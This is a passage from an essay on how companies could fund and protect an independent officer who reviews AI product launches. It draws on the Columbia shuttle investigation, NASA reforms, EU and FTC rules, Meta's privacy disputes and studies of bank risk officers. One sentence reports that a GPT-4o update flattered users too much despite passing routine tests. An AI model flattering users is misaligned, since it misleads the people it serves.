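Companies can also save time and money by using software to review products. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex issues.

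Meta's defence is partly reasonable. An officer with 240 changes to review and 20 hours for each would do better to let software clear the trivial ones and spend the time on the rest. But if the software classifies a change as low-risk from the product team's questionnaire, its approval relies entirely on the team's own account and adds no independent check. Software that runs the officer's own tests on the product is much more useful, because it gives the officer information that did not come from the team.

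Automated tests also detect only the problems that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, although it had done well on the company's routine tests.

The officer can check the software by having people review a random sample of the changes it approved. If reviewers examine 300 approvals and find no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1 per cent, by the same 3/*n* rule. The company would have to set aside staff time for this, so automation reduces the need for reviewers but doesn't remove it.

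### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

NASA gave its safety staff duties without secure funding for decades. On 16 January 2003, foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

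The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle managers had shared their belief that the foam strike was no danger before anyone had analysed it. Engineers then estimated the damage with a mathematical model that tests had validated only for debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. The engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The safety staff at the meetings were mostly silent.

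The investigators blamed this silence partly on money. The shuttle programme bought safety work from the safety offices at NASA's centres, and its budget affected how much it could buy. The programme was paying the people who were supposed to oversee it. The safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis of their own. In a dispute, they could approve the programme's conclusions without checking them or argue in a meeting against people who almost always had more information. Their position was close to that of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, except that they also depended on the programme for their jobs. The investigators thought that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test how well the panels on the wing's front edge withstood a blow, as the investigators themselves did after the accident.

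NASA had been warned about this funding arrangement. In 1990 congressional auditors argued that its safety offices should be funded centrally, but NASA did not make the change. Two years before the accident, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Space Shuttle Program Management Safety Observations* (2001) showed that money for shuttle safety staff at the Johnson Space Center came from parts of the programme such as the orbiter and the fuel tank. The division had 22 civil servants and 120 contract staff, but it was weak because it depended on the programme.

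Nobody can know whether independent funding would have saved the crew. The investigators also blamed schedule pressure, years of tight budgets and a habit of treating past foam strikes as proof that foam was harmless. They did find an encouraging comparison in the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the U.S. Air Force and has its own laboratories and no stake in cost or schedule. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. But those figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups of launches may have differed in many other ways.

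The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, decide on every exception to them and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, explained why in an article by Graham Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." For an AI officer, the equivalent would be a separate budget and a bonus that does not depend on the release date.

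### What NASA did next

Universe Today's *NASA Creates an Independent Safety Centre* reports that NASA announced a new Engineering and Safety Center while the investigation was still under way. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, said the agency needed to verify its engineering and safety standards independently. By the following year the centre was running its own tests and analyses across the agency, according to NASA (2004).

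The technical authority was harder to create. In a NASA statement, O'Keefe called it one of the investigators' most difficult organisational recommendations. The agency first gave the authority to individual experts and paid them from a central pool. By April 2005, officials listed an independently funded authority among their reforms (Government Executive, *Management Makeover*, 2005). Four months later, seven members of the group that assessed NASA's reforms warned that looking at the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, 2005). In 2006, under a new administrator, NASA began moving the authority into its existing engineering departments.

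NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains the later rules, which kept part of what the investigators had wanted. The people who hold technical authority get their funding from outside the programme. The programme must follow their decisions on exceptions to their own requirements unless it wins an appeal to a higher level. In other disputes, a programme manager may generally go ahead "at risk" after informing the next level up. The right of appeal matters because an officer who isn't responsible for cost has little reason to stop asking for tests.

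NASA pays its technical authorities independently of the programme, but the programme still pays the engineers who do the detailed analysis. Much of what the technical authorities know therefore comes from people on the programme's payroll. An AI company could easily make the same compromise by paying the officer independently but leaving every tester in the product team. NASA at least had a separate centre that could run its own tests.

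### Who sets the sum

Suppose the bookkeeping company spends $30m a year on development and makes 12 launches. It could fund the AI officer with 2 per cent of development spending, a $50,000 charge to the product team for each launch, or a fixed sum of $600,000 approved by the board. Each method gives the officer $600,000 in the first year.

If the company cuts development spending by a third, the officer's 2 per cent share of it falls to $400,000, perhaps just as a smaller team is hurrying to release the same number of products. Development spending is also a poor guide to risk. Connecting a bought-in model to customers' bank accounts might cost only $100,000, and 2 per cent of that would pay for 100 test runs.

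If the officer is funded by a charge per launch, the product team can save money by combining 12 launches into six. That halves the officer's income but leaves just as much to test. The charge also gives the officer a reason to want more launches, since the reviewers' jobs depend on them. Charging for each review, whether or not the officer approves the product, would help a little. But if the product team could choose how much review to buy, the arrangement would still resemble NASA's purchases of safety work.

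A sum approved by the board avoids these problems, but it can easily become outdated. If launches double during the year, the officer has half as much money to test each one. Directors may also know too little about testing to judge whether $600,000 is enough, so they may accept the chief executive's figure.

Other companies' budgets offer little guidance, because AI companies publish very few figures on safety staff or computing time. The best-known figure is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. The team did research and did not review launches, but the case suggests that a published percentage offers little protection if managers can still turn down each request. Not For Private Gain has asked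 OpenAI to publish specific numbers for the resources its safety committee receives, so that outsiders can follow them from year to year.

A board-approved sum with a reserve seems the best of these arrangements. The board would set the basic budget each year based on the planned launches and the harm they could do, and only the board could cut it. The officer could draw on the reserve without permission when a test gave an unexpected result, and would explain the spending afterwards. Guaranteed money could lead to some waste because the officer has less reason to economise, but the board can review the results of the extra tests before it renews the reserve. At the bookkeeping company, a reserve of $60,000 would have let the officer order the 400 runs on the day the first payment went to the wrong account, without asking the head of product.

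## Reporting line: access to the board and protection from dismissal

A $60,000 reserve would pay for the tests, but the officer may hesitate to order them if the chief executive can dismiss the officer or withhold their bonus. An AI officer's freedom to judge a launch depends partly on who holds those powers and on whether the officer can go to the board without asking that person first.

### What "reports to the board" can mean

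When a company says its AI officer reports to the board, it may mean that the board sets the officer's goals and pay, hires and fires the officer, receives the officer's reports, or lets the officer approach it alone. A company can give the board one of these roles and leave the others to management. It can therefore make the claim truthfully even if the officer only sends directors a document once a quarter.

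Goals and pay influence the officer all year round. Suppose the chief executive of the bookkeeping company promises the officer a bonus if all 12 of the year's launches go out on time. Holding back the payment agent until Wednesday would cost the officer that bonus, whatever the reporting line. It would be better to reward the officer for answering within the deadline and giving sound reasons. Paying for each fault found would be a mistake because it would reward exaggerating small ones.

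Dismissal is the strongest threat to the officer's independence, but control over the appointment may matter just as much, because a chief executive who can't remove an officer may still be able to hire one who is too timid to withhold a launch.

Anyone who handles the officer's reports before they reach the board can change what directors learn. If the head of product edits the officer's report on the payment agent, the directors may learn only that testing is nearly finished.

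Direct access to the board matters most when time is short. An officer who has it could telephone a director the same day. Without it, the officer would have to ask the chief executive for a place on the agenda of a board meeting that might be three weeks away, and then address the board in front of the chief executive.

An officer who has access to the board but no protection from dismissal may be dismissed after using that access once. The American sentencing guidelines require direct access for whoever runs a compliance programme, but the provision does not specify who sets that person's pay or who may dismiss them.

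### Dual reporting

Under dual reporting, an executive handles the AI officer's daily matters, such as leave, travel expenses and office space, because directors don't have time to. A committee of the board appoints the officer, sets their goals and pay, and decides whether to remove them. Heads of internal audit commonly report this way. An AI officer would send each report to the executive and the committee at the same time, so the executive could comment on it but not alter it.

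The executive may see the officer every day, while the committee may do so only four times a year. When the committee rates the officer's work, it will be tempted to ask the executive for an assessment. If it then approves whatever the executive drafts, the executive sets the officer's pay in practice. This is the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole described, with the directors as the uninformed superior. To avoid this, the committee could ask internal audit to examine a sample of the officer's decisions.

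An executive who cannot dismiss the officer could still put pressure on them by delaying their hires, moving their best tester to another team or filling their week with other work. The company should write down which decisions belong to the executive, and let the officer take disputes about the boundary to the committee. An officer may also resign without any vote on removal because colleagues have made the job unbearable, so the committee should talk privately to every officer who leaves.

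### The independence condition

The reporting line is independent only if nobody between the officer and the board receives a reward for the launch under review. A person is "between" them if they set the officer's goals or pay, can dismiss the officer, or can change or hold back the officer's reports. A "reward" is a bonus, promotion or personal target that depends on this launch or its date. Small shareholdings and company-wide profit sharing don't count, because otherwise almost every employee and many directors would fail the test.

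The condition applies to one launch at a time, but it is simpler to choose an executive whose pay never depends on a launch. The head of the company's payroll software could supervise the officer during the review of the bookkeeping agent, but someone else would have to take over whenever payroll software came up for review. Two heads of product might also go easy on each other's launches.

The condition is harder to meet when the chief executive is the product's champion. If the bookkeeping agent was the chief executive's idea and half of their bonus depends on it, the chief executive is effectively part of the product team. Moving the officer under another executive, such as the finance director or the general counsel, would not solve the problem if the chief executive sets that person's pay too. The committee itself has to make the decisions about the officer's job, and the chief executive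 should leave the room while it does. The committee should also take over the power to override the officer on this product, because the chief executive would otherwise be making a decision that affects their own bonus.

A founder who controls most of the shareholders' votes can usually replace the directors, so a board committee may be only as independent as the founder allows. Moving the officer's reporting line from the founder to the board may therefore change very little unless the company also makes committee members harder to remove or gives somebody outside the company a say.

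Colleagues listen to an officer who is also a founder, and a founder with enough votes is hard to dismiss. But a founder with shares may gain a great deal from the launch. In the earlier example, waiting four weeks to launch left the company an expected $3.6m worse off. If share values follow the company's profits, a founder with 10 per cent of the shares would lose $360,000 by insisting on the delay, compared with $360 for an employee with 0.01 per cent.

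The founder's shares encourage some care, because an accident would hurt the company too, but they give the founder no reason to count the harm to outsiders. A founder can give valuable advice on a launch, but somebody with much less at stake should decide whether to approve it.

### Three legal models

Lawmakers and regulators have set detailed reporting lines for officers who check on their own employers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who advises on and monitors the use of personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have a compliance function. Article 41, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets out the position of the head of that function.

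The American model applies to a single company. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of violating an earlier privacy order. Facebook settled, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the settlement's terms into effect in April 2020, with two commissioners dissenting.

| | GDPR, Article 38 | Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Facebook order |
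|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Company chooses | Company chooses; management body must ensure independence | Company chooses; independent board committee approves |
| Goals and pay | No instructions on the officer's tasks; no penalty for performing them | No rule on pay | No rule on pay |
| Removal | Not for performing the tasks | Only with the management body's prior approval | Only with a majority vote of the committee |
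| Recipient of reports | Highest level of management | Management body | Chief executive and an outside assessor |
| Private access to directors | No explicit right | Right to warn the management body, but not explicitly alone | For the assessor, but not explicitly for the officers |
| Power over launches | Advice | Advice and monitoring | Review before launch, with no named holder of a veto |

None of the three gives the board control of the officer's pay. A chief executive could obey every rule on removal and still refuse the officer a pay rise. The GDPR's ban on penalties should cover this, but the officer would have to prove why it was refused.

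### Data protection officers and the X-FAB case

Under Article 38, the company may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. It must also involve the officer properly and in good time, and provide the resources the work requires. But the officer can only advise. If the bookkeeping company's officer had the same position, the chief executive could hear the objection on Wednesday and still launch on Friday, as long as the officer wasn't dismissed or penalised for objecting.

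The protection also depends on the employer's reason for the dismissal, which is hard to prove. A company that wants to dismiss a troublesome officer may cite a reorganisation instead. Some national laws are therefore stricter and allow dismissal only for just cause.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a law in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). An employee known as FC was both the company's data protection officer and the chair of its works council, which represents staff. According to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*, the company dismissed FC as data protection officer at the request of the regional data protection authority. FC asked the German courts to declare the dismissal ineffective, and the company argued that holding both roles risked a conflict of interest.

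Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO's Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023) explains that the court held that national law may require just cause to dismiss a data protection officer, as long as this does not undermine the GDPR's aims. Without that limit, a law could make it impossible to remove an officer who was unable to do the job independently.

The court held that, to avoid a conflict of interest, an officer's other duties must not include deciding the purposes and means of processing personal data. Otherwise, the officer would be checking their own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering the company's organisation among other things, according to Hunton's *CJEU clarifies rules on conflict of interest in relation to DPO role*. Matheson's *Two hats many clashes* gives the common example of a data protection officer who is also chief operating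 officer or chief technology officer.

FC's case shows that someone independent of management can still have a conflict of interest. The chair of a works council represents employees and may often disagree with managers, but can have a conflict if the council helps decide how the company uses personal data. An AI officer who had designed an agent's safeguards would have a similar problem when judging whether they worked, even with no bonus at stake. By analogy, a small company that makes its chief technology officer the AI officer would fail the court's test. Refusing a launch does not create the same conflict, because the officer does not choose what the product is for or how it works.

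### Compliance heads at large platforms

Under Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, a company needs its management body's approval before it removes the head of compliance, whatever the reason. The head also has an explicit right to raise concerns with that body and warn it about risks.

How much this helps depends on who belongs to the management body, which may include the chief executive and other senior managers. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes the head as reporting directly to "the management", though it also calls for a compliance function independent of operations. Even so, a company could apparently satisfy Article 41 while letting executives who had championed the product help make the final decision on removing the head, which would fail the independence condition.

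The Act requires platforms to assess risks every year and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks, as legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* sets out. But Article 41 does not require the head's approval before deployment.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether these officers have much influence. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in April and July 2026. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the April findings concerned children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, and the July findings concerned addictive design. If the Commission is right, the head of compliance may have missed the problems, or may have warned the management body and failed to persuade it, and the company would look the same from outside either way.

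### The Facebook order

Of the three models, the order gives compliance officers the strongest job protection. One of the officers must be the chief privacy officer for product. A board committee of independent directors approves each appointment, and the company can remove an officer only if a majority of the committee agrees. The FTC presented this in an announcement as taking the power of removal away from Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

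Zuckerberg also controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so the FTC had to protect the committee as well. The order required Facebook to change its corporate charter. Removing a member for good-faith committee work now takes two-thirds of the voting power, which was more than Zuckerberg controlled, according to the FTC (2019). The same threshold applies if shareholders give another reason as a pretext. A founder with 55 per cent of the votes, for example, would need about another 12 per cent from other shareholders.

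A separate committee of independent directors controls nominations to the board and recommends who joins or leaves the privacy committee, so the founder cannot directly appoint a friendly committee or easily dismiss an unfriendly one. The founder keeps some influence by voting in director elections. But the arrangement is a serious attempt at the hardest case, and a founder-led AI company could copy most of it without waiting for a regulator.

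The order also requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's information. For riskier ones, it must write down the dangers, the safeguards, and its reasons for rejecting other safeguards it knew about. The company must also record whether each review led to approval, approval with conditions or rejection. These records cover the products that Facebook went on to launch, so any product launched despite a rejection should appear in them.

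That makes overrides visible but does not prevent them. The order allows a review to end in a "decision or recommendation" and does not name anyone whose refusal would stop a launch. The outside assessor receives the list once a quarter, so a rejected product could be in use for months before the list arrives.

The officers have weak access to the directors they depend on. Their quarterly report goes to the chief executive and the assessor. The committee hears from management each quarter and meets the assessor without management present. The order does not forbid officers to speak to the committee alone, but it gives them no right to do so. An officer who disagreed with the chief executive might have to rely on the assessor to tell the committee.

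Every quarter, the officers and the chief executive must each certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects. An officer's refusal to sign would alert the regulator, which gives the chief executive a reason to take the officers' objections seriously. But officers may rely on statements from knowledgeable staff, so a signature does not prove that the officer personally checked anything.

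### What happened at Meta

Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) claimed that the agreement had already fundamentally changed how the company worked. But in 2023 the FTC required Meta to explain why the agency should not tighten the order, alleging that the company had failed to set up an effective privacy programme, according to an account by the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court.

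The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* also alleges, more specifically, that Meta misled users about how long outside apps could receive their data and about whom children could talk to on Messenger Kids. Most of this conduct took place before April 2020, so it is weak evidence about the new officers and committee, but the broader allegation about the privacy programme is relevant to them. Among other changes, the FTC proposed that at least one committee member should have recent experience at a nonprofit that works on privacy, consumer protection or civil liberties.

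Meta calls the allegations meritless. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Meta's Bid To Halt FTC Hearing Over Teens' Data* reports that the company said it had spent more than $5.5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. That much spending suggests that the order changed something, but Meta could have spent the money without giving reviewers more influence over launches.

The legal dispute has so far been mainly about who may change the settlement. A trial judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over it, but the appeals court disagreed in May 2025 (Mealey's *D.C. Circuit*, 2025). In April 2026 the government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November, more than three years after the FTC made its allegation, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, had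 control (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

In a related case, a New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other subjects, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The following month, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The case concerned what Meta told the public and did not decide whether it had followed the FTC's order.

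Staff cuts at Meta in October 2025 exposed a gap in the officers' protection. The company laid off more than 100 people who reviewed products for risk, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Michel Protti, the privacy chief for product, said technology could now handle routine reviews. But The Week also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing product development.

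Both explanations could be true. Protti held the job that the order protects, and may sincerely have thought that fewer reviewers were enough. But the order sets no minimum number of staff, so a company could keep a protected officer and still shrink the team whose findings the officer reports. An AI officer's budget therefore needs the same protection as their job.

The job protection is hard to judge. Protti still held his post in August 2026, when he signed Meta's settlement with a large group of states over children's use of its apps. This might mean that the protection worked, or that nobody wanted to remove him. Junior employees have less protection. WYSU (2025) reports that a former employee who criticised Meta's faster risk reviews to NPR asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

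The states' settlement with Meta relies instead mainly on an independent auditor working with six state attorneys general for enforcement, according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026). An outside auditor has no career at Meta to protect, but will usually arrive after the product has launched.

### Objections to a direct line to the board

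Directors work part-time and know less than executives, so an appeal to them may get a slow or poor answer, which is a serious weakness in disputes over launches. Facebook's privacy committee has to meet at least four times a year. If it met every 13 weeks, a dispute would wait six or seven weeks on average, unless a few directors could meet sooner.

Part-time directors are much better suited to decisions about the officer's appointment, pay and removal, which can usually wait for an ordinary meeting. They can settle the Friday dispute without being engineers if they know that the officer wants five more days, what the 400 trials could reveal and what a late launch would cost. A committee that regularly reviews launches, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does, should also get better at asking questions.

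Directors can also have someone independent read the details before management briefs them. Under the Facebook order, the assessor receives the quarter's privacy decisions at least 21 days before the committee meets, and the assessor's findings may not rely primarily on management's assurances.

An officer who goes over executives' heads may also lose allies and information. Engineers may stop mentioning problems early if they expect to hear about them from a director. Regular private meetings reduce this risk. If the officer meets the committee alone every quarter, rather than only in a crisis, nobody can infer that a particular meeting is a complaint.

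The officer should normally tell the executive concerned before raising a dispute with the board. The executive can then correct a factual mistake or agree to the extra tests. Some resentment will remain, and a head of product who has lost an argument in front of the directors may share less information next time. This is another reason to make sharing test results compulsory.

Protection from dismissal could shelter an officer who is lazy, biased or wrong, so the officer still answers to the committee. The committee can remove them for missing deadlines, ignoring evidence or refusing launches without naming a test result that would change their mind, but it should not remove them because a refusal was expensive or unpopular. A fixed term would also let the company replace a mediocre officer without proving misconduct. The committee should decide on any renewal, because an officer who needed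 the chief executive's support would have a reason to become more agreeable as the term ran out.

Directors will find it hard to tell an overcautious officer from an unlucky one. Suppose that one in ten of a good officer's refusals leads to the discovery of a serious fault. The chance that 20 refusals in a row would reveal nothing is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so even a long run of apparently needless delays would be weak evidence of overcaution. At a company with 12 launches a year, 20 refusals could take several years to accumulate. The directors will mostly have to judge the officer on the quality of the reasons he or she gave at the time.

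## Whether independence lowers risk: evidence from banks

A company with 12 launches a year has too few to show much about whether an independent officer prevents accidents. Banks offer better statistical evidence because there are hundreds of them, they do similar work and they publish their results. Many had a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risks across the business, from bad loans to trading losses. These officers differed in rank, pay and reporting line, which researchers could look up in company filings from before 2007. The financial crisis of 2007–08 then tested all the banks at about the same time.

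The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) call for an independent risk function led by a chief risk officer with enough stature, resources and access to the board. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, according to the executive summary by the Bank for International Settlements.

### The reporting line

The most direct test of the reporting line comes from Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared the share returns of 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008 with how the banks were organised in 2006. They knew the reporting line at only 85 banks, most of them large. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six, while the other 72 had a different arrangement.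 Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance director.

The table compares each small group with the other banks, after allowing for 14 further features such as size, capital and the share of assets in loans. The intervals are calculated from the paper's coefficients and t-statistics.

| | Officer reports to the board | Officer reports to the chief executive |
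|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 7 | 6 |
| Difference in share return | 24 percentage points higher | 28 percentage points lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 7 to 41 points higher | 0 to 55 points lower |
| Difference in return on equity, 2007–08 | 9.5 points higher | 16.6 points lower |

The two groups are 52 points apart, at a time when the average bank in the sample lost about 26 per cent of its share value. That gap is too large to attribute to a single reporting line. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, which depends on 13 banks. One or two unusual banks could have changed it a lot, and the intervals are wide even if the statistical model is right.

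Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants growth may ignore warnings from an officer whose job is to limit the risks of growing. Giving the officer a high rank did not seem to solve this problem. All six officers who reported to the chief executive also sat on their bank's executive board, and a seat there was not significantly related to returns.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a higher share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, and so to take risks that looked profitable at the time. This complicates the case for reporting to the board, because a direct line is of limited use when the directors want more risk. An AI officer could have the same trouble with a board that sees its main task as beating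 a competitor to market.

### Rank, pay and the board's attention

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of the whole risk function at 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. By 2008 all of them had a chief risk officer, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so the job title alone no longer distinguished one from another.

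Their index combines six features. Four concern the officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than average. The weights are chosen to capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. The main index leaves out the reporting line, so it measures power and attention more than independence. A version that included whether the main management risk committee reported to the board gave similar results.

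Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days, about 12 days a year. The average was 4.7 per cent a day. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11 per cent less of this risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5 to 13 per cent less risk, depending on the method. Shareholders would then lose 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on a typical bad day instead of 4.7, which is a useful but modest improvement.

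Individual banks fit the pattern only loosely. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 before the crisis and Citigroup, which needed a much larger government rescue, scored 0.48. But Wachovia scored an above-average 0.83 and came close to collapse in 2008.

When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, higher relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits in the crisis, and a better committee mainly with lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans. Similarly, in the main comparison by Aebi and colleagues, having a risk committee was associated with share returns 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. A committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average was about four. Frequent meetings may partly reflect a board that was already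 attentive, so a company could not expect the same benefit from adding meetings.

The remaining favourable study concerns mortgages that lenders made and then sold to investors. This case is closer to an AI launch, because the lender could pass much of the loss from a bad decision to others. In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) compared the quality of these loans with the power of the lender's risk manager, measured by the manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli report the result that lenders with relatively powerful risk managers had lower default rates. Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, so outside supervision apparently did not substitute for a strong risk manager inside the firm.

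Pay is an awkward measure of power, though. A lender may pay its risk manager well because it is already cautious about the quality of its loans, in which case the salary results from that caution rather than causing it.

### Cause and effect

The same doubt applies to all these results. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a high rank, without the officer changing anything. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them, and a simple comparison would then make strong officers look less effective than they are.

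Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, which would fit banks hiring officers to handle the danger. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower defaults.) But banks whose shares fell most on their worst days during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests a lasting difference in culture.

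The researchers tried to separate the risk officer's effect from that of the bank's culture in two main ways. One was to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes any cultural difference that stays constant. The link between the officer's independence and lower risk held. But this comparison doesn't rule out the effect of changes in culture, for example when a new chief executive cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same month.

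The other was to look for a change in the risk function that came from outside the bank. Most banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated how much other banks of similar size had done so and used that figure to predict the bank's own index in later years. A higher predicted index was associated with lower risk. The method works only if the behaviour of similar-sized banks affected a bank's later risk solely through the bank's own risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli give reasons to believe this, including the different causes of the two crises, but banks of similar size may also have followed one another into the same markets.

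Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in risk appetite cannot explain the whole relationship, but concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate. That seems fair, though one of their own checks gives some reason for caution. Banks with strong risk functions appeared to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the calculation allowed for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable outside source of variation.

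The effect of risk officers is easier to test when the law requires banks to appoint them, because the banks that have one are no longer just the cautious ones that chose to. After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act required listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* uses these rules as a natural experiment. This avoids much of the problem of reverse causation, but it tests only the effect of having the officer and the committee, not whom the officer should report to. A bank that appoints an officer only because the law requires it may also give the officer little power.

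Losses may also be a poor measure of risk management. In *Risk Management Failures*, Stulz (2022) distinguishes a flawed assessment of a risk from a reasonable decision to take a risk that turns out badly. A bank with an excellent risk officer can lose money in a crisis, and a careless bank can avoid losses by luck. Some of this luck averages out in a sample of hundreds of banks, but it may not in a sample of seven.

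### Officers who encouraged risk

By contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) linked chief risk officers to greater risk-taking. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, when regulators were trying to control risk-taking. Holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then soared. According to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), an article by the software vendor Ncontracts, the study covered the 157 largest American banks, and those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

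Part of the explanation is how chief risk officers saw their job. Earlier research had found that compliance professionals tend to exaggerate the danger of punishment, because that makes their work more important. UC Irvine's notice of a talk by Dobbin, *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), contrasts them with chief risk officers, whose training had taught them to maximise risk-adjusted returns, or to earn as much as possible for a given amount of risk.

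The difference matters most when a bank is below its risk limit. Suppose a bank allows its traders to risk a loss of $100m and they usually risk $70m. An officer whose aim is to avoid losses will be glad of the $30m margin. An officer who wants the best return within the limit will see it as wasted capacity and look for ways to use it. Pernell says in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers came to think the margin for error did not serve shareholders, and promoted derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the limit.

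The other part of the explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad. Appointing a risk officer was a visible step to control risk, so a bank's other managers may have become less careful afterward. This could happen even if the officer was cautious. The worry that product teams will leave the AI officer to find their mistakes is a narrower version of the same problem.

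A University of Toronto article unfairly compares the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. The officers mostly did what their profession regarded as good work. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of how these officers understood their role as a "business partner", found that some wanted to influence major decisions, while others wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance.

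These findings are easier to reconcile with the favourable studies than they seem. Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank appointed an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at how much standing the officer had. An officer with a title but little power could make others feel freer to take risks without being able to stop them. The outcomes also differ, since the first study counted derivatives and the second counted losses and bad days. Reverse causation is also possible, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire someone who understands them.

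For an AI company, the practical lesson is that an officer who is independent of the product team can still sincerely hold the wrong goal. Suppose a safety framework allows a launch if a test shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the company tells its officer to get as much AI as possible into use within the framework, many products will probably have measured rates just under that limit. If the test misses some failures, the true rates of those products will be above it. An officer whose job is to prevent harm has a reason to ask how accurate the test is and to want some margin.

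### When traders' pay outweighs the risk manager

Even an independent officer with the right goal may fail. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, examine when this happens. They start with traders who were in effect selling insurance against rare events, such as a wave of defaults. These trades earn a premium every year but, on rare occasions, lose a very large amount. The risk manager is supposed to stop the bank from treating the whole premium as income and ensure it holds enough capital to cover the rare large loss. Before the crisis, risk managers failed to do this.

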